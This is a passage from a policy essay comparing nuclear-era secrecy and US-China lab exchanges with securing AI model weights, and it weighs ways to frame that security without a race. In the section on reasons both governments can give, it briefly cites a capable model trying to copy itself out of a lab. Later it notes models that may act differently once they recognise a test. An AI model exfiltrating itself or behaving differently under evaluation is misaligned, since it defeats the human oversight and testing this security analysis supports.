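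Franck and colleagues did see a use for secrecy, though. If an agreement looked unlikely, they thought it might be better to keep the bomb hidden for a while, so that other countries would enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork". They added that if other countries already knew about the project, hiding it would only create more mistrust.

According to CERN Courier, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the physicist Arthur Compton that the welfare of mankind came before that of the United States, but challenged him to name an agency that could do more for mankind than the United States. People who want democracies to hold a decisive lead in AI reason similarly.

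The United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, and two weeks later Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one four years later, on 29 August 1949, which was about as long as Franck and colleagues had expected a rival to need.

In 1946, Washington offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. *A Report on the international control of atomic energy* (Barnard, 1946), which Robert Oppenheimer helped to write, proposed that an international authority should run the mines and plants needed for a bomb programme. The financier Bernard Baruch took a version of the plan to the United Nations that June and called it a choice "between the quick and the dead". This appeal to a shared threat failed. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.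 The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. A Soviet official might have agreed that the bomb endangered humanity and still refused to open his country's mines while only the Americans had it.

While the talks continued, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default and stopped officials from sharing it even with allies. Congress had tightened the bill after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The law came too late to protect the most valuable secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Historians commonly estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two.

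Stalin's programme was well under way before the US passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, so neither the law nor the reasons Congress gave for it can explain the Soviet effort. The law may have had more effect on Britain, a US ally. British scientists had helped to build the bomb, and in January 1947, after Washington had stopped sharing nuclear information with them, the British government decided to make its own. Britain might have wanted a bomb anyway, but its decision suggests that secrecy can push a country to act even when, as in this case, nobody in Washington has called it an adversary.

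### Chinese and American weapons scientists

In the 1990s, the United States was sharing some nuclear know-how with China. Hecker (2026) recalls how this began in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. He directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and had seen the Soviet collapse leave Russian weapons scientists and materials at risk. When he first visited China in March 1994, he found safety and security practices at a leading civilian nuclear institute "lax or non-existent". That October he and four colleagues visited the main Chinese weapons laboratory, in Mianyang. Their hosts were open about a good deal but did not mention that China carried out a nuclear test that week.

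The Clinton administration approved exchanges between US and Chinese weapons laboratories because it wanted China to sign a ban on nuclear tests, guard its nuclear materials better and stop helping Pakistan's nuclear programme. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford critique, challenges the charges that ended them. In it, Marco Di Capua, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory who took part in the exchanges, writes that one long-term aim was to show that weapons laboratories could share information for arms control without endangering national security.

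The Americans took the risk of spying seriously from the start. Five government bodies, including the Pentagon and the White House, supervised the programme and approved its topics. Chinese visitors could not enter classified areas, except to visit the laboratory's director. American delegations brought their own interpreters, travelled as a group and spoke only English. Counterintelligence staff briefed them before each trip and questioned them afterwards. The programme employed the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of three American laboratories. Chinese scientists had hoped for joint research on lasers and shock waves, but Washington limited the work mostly to nuclear safeguards, export controls and ways of monitoring treaties.

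In the summer of 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at an institute outside Beijing, and they published a manual on it in both languages. Late that year they planned four further steps:

- joint work on detecting nuclear tests from seismic signals;
- use of one of the demonstrated techniques at a Chinese fuel plant;
- a tabletop rehearsal of an on-site inspection under the test ban;
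- talks on how to verify a ban on making material for bombs.

Within a few months China had begun to cancel the exchanges.

### The Cox Report

The House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, in June 1998 to investigate whether satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. In October the committee also took up the weapons laboratories, after learning that a Chinese informant had given the CIA a document in 1995 with details of the W-88, an advanced American warhead for submarine missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* notes that the committee was bipartisan and approved its report unanimously.

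The version of the Cox Committee's report released in May 1999 said that China had "stolen design information on the United States' most advanced thermonuclear weapons". The section on nuclear weapons filled only 35 of about 900 pages but got most of the attention. American intelligence agencies had already published their own review, *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, which confirmed that China had obtained classified information by espionage. A panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel*. This and other reviews support some of the committee's charges more strongly than others.

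| What the committee charged | What other reviews found |
|---|---|
| China stole design information on the most advanced American warheads | China did obtain basic design information on several, including the W-88, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had blueprints |
| China will use the information in its next warheads | China probably used it to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones |
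| Exchanges between laboratories were a route for secrets | Johnston and colleagues say that the committee offered no evidence |
| Security at the laboratories failed minimal standards | A presidential panel also found a dismal record, though the committee never defined the standards |

The espionage was therefore real, but the case against the exchanges was weak. The best-known prosecution, of the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, did not settle the matter. Lee spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, and the judge apologised to him. The *New York Times*, whose March 1999 story about the suspected theft had caused a political uproar, later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker nevertheless calls Lee's breaches of security "egregious".

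Hecker and Di Capua have reason to defend work they took part in, and others still dispute their view. The Washington Times (2023) lists the exchanges among the ways American technology reached China's weapons programme. It also cites a private intelligence firm's finding that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, only fifteen of them as laboratory staff, travelled to China between 1987 and 2021 to help with sensitive projects. That is evidence of successful recruitment, but it does not show that the supervised exchanges leaked anything.

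Hecker describes a drawback of contact between the laboratories that Di Capua leaves out. He thinks Chinese scientists came more to learn how Americans organised research than to get particular secrets, and that China later rebuilt its weapons laboratories on the American model. They learned this mostly from earlier visits, American universities and scientists who returned home, but contact between laboratories presumably helped. A programme can therefore strengthen a rival even if it protects every classified document. China's arsenal has since grown from a few hundred warheads to perhaps 600.

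### What the accusation cost

China made the first cancellations in February 1999, a month after the committee sent its classified report to the White House. Ambassador Sha Zukang withdrew from a meeting at an American weapons laboratory, telling his hosts that the presence of a Chinese official there would inflame passions further. American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade three months later, so the bombing cannot have started the freeze, though it may have prolonged it. American agencies and members of Congress also discouraged contact.

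The uproar led to some improvements in security. Congress created a new agency within the Energy Department to run the nuclear weapons complex, and the Cox Committee (1999) asked the president to report at least every six months on measures against Chinese spying. Ending the exchanges probably added little protection, since they were closely supervised and covered unclassified subjects. It also meant that the laboratories lost the four planned projects and one of their few ways to learn about the Chinese weapons programme. Panofsky's *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* criticised the committee for not weighing such benefits against the losses it alleged.

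An attempt to resume the exchanges nearly tested the effect of words alone. In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons laboratory, told Hecker that he would like to start again. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese warhead research, set the condition that the Energy Department write a letter saying the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, favoured resuming. He could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", because the Cox Report had persuaded officials otherwise. The Obama administration did not write the letter either.

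Hu said the wording mattered because Chinese newspapers had repeated the American charge of theft and the Chinese public had believed it. People sneered at the scientists who had built the country's bombs, and even some of their relatives doubted them, so the government held a gala to give the scientists medals. The accusation had humiliated the people who would have had to argue in Beijing for working with the Americans.

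General hostility does not explain the failure, because relations between the two governments were otherwise good. Secretary of State Colin Powell had said in 2003 that they were the best since Nixon's first visit. However, Hecker's account rests on private conversations, and Qian may have set a condition he expected Washington to refuse. China also had another partner in Russia, whose weapons laboratories had begun working with China's in 1992 on subjects closer to weapons design than the Americans would discuss. In 2020 the head of the Chinese laboratory was still writing to the Russians about their long cooperation.

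The Cox affair shows more about the effects of accusations than about the effects of security. China had accepted counterintelligence officers, escorts and closed buildings for years, and withdrew from cooperation only when Americans publicly called its scientists thieves. The affair is therefore more like the AI distillation charges of 2026 than like security for model weights, although the 1999 accusation did far more damage to the cooperation it affected.

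Such suspicions have returned in the nuclear field. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 congressional investigators counted about 4,350 research papers from the previous two years that had Energy Department support and involved Chinese institutes. They linked about half to China's defence research base. Hecker says their report "sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report", though the links in it are a more concrete worry than anything the Cox Committee showed about the exchanges.

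### Terrorism as the reason

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans began to cite nuclear terrorism as a reason for China to cooperate. When Hecker raised it in 2004, his Chinese colleagues told him it was not a problem in China, and he needed several visits and workshops to change their minds. The approaching Beijing Olympics also helped persuade them. Before the 2008 Games, American and Chinese agencies strengthened the protection of 11 facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites.

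President Obama made nuclear terrorism the subject of four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, and China's president attended every one. This process led to a 2011 agreement to set up a nuclear security centre near Beijing, which opened on 18 March 2016. The centre trains people from China and elsewhere in Asia to guard nuclear material, and tests equipment for doing so. Hecker considers it one of the most modern centres of its kind.

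This cooperation produced more practical results than the exchanges of the 1990s, but it took place almost entirely at civilian sites. Hecker believes it greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, including military ones, because Chinese civilian experts passed on what they had learned. Elsewhere he admits the Americans are not sure how much the weapons complex adopted. The shared threat led power stations and research institutes to cooperate, but Qian's unanswered condition kept most weapons scientists from taking part.

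Cooperation was also more likely because the two presidents were on good terms, and because China was building reactors quickly, needed expertise and wanted the Olympics to pass safely. Terrorism may have given both governments a respectable reason to do what they already wanted. Such a reason would still be useful, since General Qian's scientists never got one.

Describing the danger as a shared threat has not protected official cooperation from the wider rivalry. Russia stayed away from the last summit, two years after it annexed Crimea. In July 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, reported that strategic competition had derailed official American and Chinese work on nuclear security. Thorpe, also writing for NTI, says that any diplomatic event can now become a battlefield, even when its subject has nothing to do with the dispute. The Beijing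 centre and the personal contacts have outlasted the government programme that produced them. Experts from both countries still meet unofficially, and did so at the centre in July 2026 (NTI 2026).

### Locks for warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents unauthorized people from setting off a nuclear weapon. A lock on a rival's bomb makes everyone safer without making the bomb more powerful. American officials publicly described the idea in 1962, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt it.

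In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese nuclear test site as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for help with such locks. He passed the request to Washington, but Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Their reading looks doubtful, because the treaty's ban on helping other countries with nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear powers, and the treaty counts China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, as an existing one. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

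In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues told the Energy Department they had inferred that the Chinese seemed to depend on careful handling of warheads instead of built-in safety. An accident that set off a warhead's conventional explosive at a single point might have caused a nuclear explosion. American warheads are designed to prevent this. The Chinese again showed interest in working on warhead safety, and Hecker recommended including it. The State Department preferred to begin with safeguards, and the Cox Report appeared before the laboratories could move on to anything more sensitive.

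The refusals probably did not keep China from improving its weapons. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had already helped China with the locks, and China said that its last nuclear test, in July 1996, had demonstrated a safer type of explosive. After 2001, Washington similarly paid for training and equipment to guard Pakistan's arsenal but withheld the lock technology.

Race framing does not explain the 1982 decision, because Washington then regarded China as a partner against the Soviet Union. Officials had reasons for caution that would apply under any framing. Explaining a warhead's lock in detail can reveal something about the warhead, and a government that trusts its weapons not to go off by accident may be more willing to put them on alert. A proposal to help a rival guard its model weights would face similar objections, even if the justification were friendly.

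### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear controls work largely by counting material. Franck and colleagues imagined inspectors keeping books on "each pound of uranium", and the system that the Americans demonstrated in 1998 kept a similar account of the contents of a storeroom. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the owner may never notice. Inspectors can count chips, but that does not show which models are running on them. Accounting for material, the least contentious subject in the nuclear exchanges, therefore has no close equivalent in weight security.

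A stolen AI model is also useful sooner than stolen weapons secrets, because it works as soon as the thief has enough chips to run it. China's designers still had to make bomb material, build warheads and test them after they had seen American secrets. Hecker thinks China's short test record, 45 or 46 explosions against more than a thousand American ones, still limits how sophisticated its warheads can be. American officials therefore have a better reason to worry about theft from AI companies than the Cox Committee had to worry about supervised visits, and they would be right to allow less access.

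The American weapons laboratories worked for the Energy Department, so officials could choose the subjects of an exchange and stop it when they wished. The weights of the leading American AI models are held by private companies. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* describes a partial precedent in GE Hitachi, a private company that held a secret laser process for enriching uranium. But the government classified that technology and had to license the plant, while AI companies decide for themselves much of what to protect, what to publish and whom to accuse. General Qian knew which department could write the letter he wanted, but a Chinese official who wanted a similar assurance about AI would need it from several competing companies as well as from Washington.

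## Ways to secure weights without presenting it as a race

An American company can change how it explains its security measures without waiting for the US government, and the US government can change how it explains them without waiting for China. Other ways of making lab security less alarming need both governments. Any approach must keep the weights as hard to steal as before and give Chinese officials less reason to see the security measures as part of a bid for dominance.

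| Option | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Justify the locks by criminals, terrorists and runaway AI agents | Begun in part: Bessent spoke of non-state actors in May, but the June directive spoke of adversaries |
| Parallel security standards, which each country adopts for itself | Begun as voluntary pledges, with no common level of security |
| Exchange advice on preventing theft by third parties | Proposed |
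| Publish test results and guard the weights | Common practice among leading American companies |
| Pair the locks with a standing offer of talks | Talks have begun, but not about lab security |
| Trade shared benefits for restraint | Proposed |

### Reasons that both governments can give

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the theft of weights without mentioning a race. The attackers in its account range from amateur hackers to nation-states, and the danger is that a thief would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a company. A Chinese official could make the same argument about weights stolen from a Chinese lab.

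Criminals are probably the easiest threat for the US and China to agree on. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi named action against online fraud as an area where cooperation had already brought results. Terrorists with biological weapons are a more familiar worry in Washington than in Beijing. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TC260, the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards, mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in one 2024 text and dropped them from a later draft. A state-linked institute tested whether models would help with hazardous chemicals, but it classed the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

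The risk of AI agents escaping human control could justify the strongest security measures. RAND designed SL3 to stop criminals, so a company that built SL5 and cited only criminals would invite suspicion. But a capable model that tried to copy itself out of a lab would start inside the network, so the lab would have reason to isolate its machines and limit outgoing data even without foreign spies. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested a closely related subject for technical exchanges in October, namely how to build closed test environments that actually contain a model. Xi's demand that AI stay "under human control" gives Chinese officials a way to endorse this reason. But in the 2024 documents, Siddiqui and colleagues found much less Chinese than American discussion of models that evade control.

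A shared threat can easily turn back into a reason to race. AsiaOne reports that the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. And if secure weights make winning more valuable, as the forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggested, they do so whatever reason officials give for securing them. Citing a shared threat doesn't weaken security, but by itself it can reduce alarm only a little.

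### Chinese worries about theft

Siddiqui and colleagues offer the best evidence that some people in China would be receptive to a shared reason for securing weights. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents. They read them in the original languages, sorted 430 passages by the risks and remedies mentioned, and graded how far the two countries agreed. They left out international declarations to focus on what each country told its own people. This makes the Chinese concern about theft more credible, since it was not expressed to please foreigners.

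They rated agreement on cybersecurity as moderate overall but found common ground on protecting weights. A Chinese industry report warned of model theft as early as 2021. Tencent later described how to prevent internal leaks and set out wider measures to protect weights. TC260 told companies to keep the systems that train models separate from those that serve users, partly to prevent leaks. In the US, President Biden's 2023 executive order and voluntary commitments asked developers to disclose who held the weights of powerful models and how they guarded them.

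Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, although his own directive also offers companies help with security. The Chinese evidence comes largely from companies, which have commercial reasons to fear leaks to local competitors, so it reveals little about what Communist Party leaders think. The two countries may also agree that theft is bad while each sees the other as the likely thief. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore recommend a subgroup of the official dialogue on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors, since skilled hackers who work for neither government should worry both.

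### Parallel rules and shared advice

Rivals can pursue a common goal separately or work on it together. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues call the first coordination and the second collaboration in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Siddiqui helped to lead both studies, so they are not independent of each other.)

Coordination has already started. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the Chinese company Zhipu joined American developers in a set of safety pledges that included protecting unreleased weights. A think tank under China's industry ministry has since had leading Chinese developers sign its own safety commitments. Parallel standards carry almost no security risk because they don't require anyone to reveal anything. They also make securing weights look like ordinary practice, since Chinese officials would find it hard to call American labs'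 security hostile when their own government tells companies to prevent leaks.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the October discussion that arms control was not yet a suitable model for AI. He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the necessary data, and that standards and guidelines were more realistic. But if each country applies a standard only to itself, neither has any assurance that the other's security measures work.

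Exchanging advice would go further. Bucknall and colleagues test each kind of technical cooperation for four dangers:

- it may advance the most capable AI everywhere;
- it may help a rival catch up;
- it may expose secrets;
- it may give a rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

Bucknall and colleagues judge that research on verification and on written protocols is easier to share than computing infrastructure or methods for testing models. Common standards for securing weights count as protocols. Better security does not make a model more capable, so the first two dangers hardly arise. The third does, because a detailed discussion of defences could reveal their weaknesses, so they would share only high-level standards.

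In their account, protocols are safe to share because they record what everybody already knows. That also limits what labs could learn from an exchange. A Chinese lab can already read RAND's published list of ways to steal weights and ways to prevent the theft, so the main benefit might be the contact itself. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly suggests discussing how each country governs AI models, without going deep into the technology. It argues from the history of nuclear locks that rivals share safety measures more easily when they have dealt with each other before.

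Good security advice could also help China hide its work. A Chinese lab that learned to vet and monitor its staff would lose fewer models to criminals, but American agencies would find it harder to recruit informants there, and an informant might be the first to reveal a broken agreement. Washington could limit the exchange to measures against ordinary criminals, such as stronger logins and narrower software interfaces. A more ambitious option is hardware that protects the weights and also produces evidence of how they are used. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that such hardware could support verifiable commitments about where a model runs and who can use it, though this is still a research proposal.

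Washington has not clearly followed up on Bessent's May promise to work on keeping models from non-state actors. In the November speech that The Straits Times reported, he talked about testing models and keeping human judgment in command, but not about theft.

### Open results and an open door

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) argues that transparency cannot protect AI labs from Chinese espionage and sabotage. It compares the labs to private nuclear facilities, for which disclosure rules would be far from sufficient. This is a good argument against publishing results instead of securing weights, but a company can do both.

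Deciding what to publish is harder. Testers try to get the best possible performance from a model, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that the techniques they use can also improve the model. Telling a model to think step by step, for example, raised scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. A company could therefore publish what a model can do and keep back the most sensitive methods, but outsiders would then find the results harder to check. Sheehan also raised the concern that some models may behave differently once they recognise a test.

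Models with published weights avoid part of this problem because anyone can test them. In a 2026 essay for The Wire China, Kristy Loke and the computer scientist Stephen Casper report that an American government centre has tested DeepSeek's models and that a Chinese state-affiliated think tank has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. They propose a joint technical working group on such models, which could later develop shared standards. They also warn that governments may be tempted to "weaponize safety standards". The American centre uses American models as its benchmark, so a Chinese company could easily see an unfavourable result as advertising for those models. Their proposal would cover models whose weights are already public, but it would not secure private weights.

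A standing offer of talks does not weaken security. Hendrycks and Khoja thought that hardening a project looked belligerent when a government also refused to talk. Whenever labs adopt stricter measures, Washington could address that concern by telling Beijing which threats the measures are meant to counter and offering to discuss them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

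The new dialogue gives them a place to do this. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides would discuss a few incidents, some already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. A model leak already reported in the press would be an easy first case. Chan also stressed that Chinese participants need a "green light from the top", so the offer is less useful when relations between the two leaders are bad.

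### Shared benefits in return for restraint

The most ambitious proposals would give China a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Its example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

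Sharing knowledge with the laggard keeps it close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, so both have a reason to keep the bargain. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. Offering the laggard only money would not work. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse. If it paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

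When the rewards for finishing first are high, however, the deal may work only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A leader far ahead has no need to bargain, and a laggard that has almost caught up presumably has too good a chance of winning to accept. The United States cannot trade knowledge that China can steal, so the deal requires weight security. But if that security widened the lead too far, Washington would have no reason to offer the deal. At present the gap may be too small. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year.

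*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading lab from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the merged lab enough money and chips to stay ahead of everyone else. The lab would produce one model, tune a version for each country, and divide the computing power for running them roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because it would mean giving up new medicines and economic growth along with the weapons. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a leader could let its rival catch up at once, but they argue that a mere promise to share would not be credible because either country might hide a better model.

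If American and Chinese researchers shared ideas freely and both governments held the weights, security would exist to keep everyone else out. This is the only option that removes the race as a reason for security. But a thief could attack whichever government guarded the weights less well. The plan also requires the two countries to have roughly equal computing power, and Washington is still tightening China's access to chips.

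*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers both treaty bodies modelled on nuclear ones and a partnership of the United States and its allies to develop advanced AI. American security agencies would guard the partnership's data centres. The paper concedes that Washington may not want to share access or benefits with any other state. If Washington refused to share, Beijing would see a heavily guarded allied project and have little reason to accept limits on its own AI development.

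### What softer language costs

Chinese officials may discount a friendlier reason for securing weights while the rest of American policy stays hostile. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the November chip restrictions as a test of how far relations could improve. Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, writes that the idea of AI as a race to be won has become deeply embedded. One speech about keeping weights from terrorists is unlikely to overcome that. Published test results, standards that outsiders can check and regular meetings would be harder to dismiss, because Chinese officials could see whether the Americans kept them up.

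Advocates who stopped mentioning China would also lose one of their best arguments at home for security strong enough to stop a state. Covino and Delaney's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, for example, begins its case with the rivalry between the two countries and America's narrow lead. Chinese readers would probably doubt that the omission was sincere, since American officials have for decades accused China of stealing technology.

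Officials can warn of Chinese spying without claiming that the point of better security is to beat China. A senator has reason to fund SL4 if Chinese intelligence, among others, is likely to try to steal a model and might lose control of the copy. That argument does not depend on seeking American dominance. It is still an accusation, and the Cox affair showed how much harm accusations can do. But it concerns what a spy service might attempt, and it does not accuse the Chinese scientists whose support any cooperation would need.
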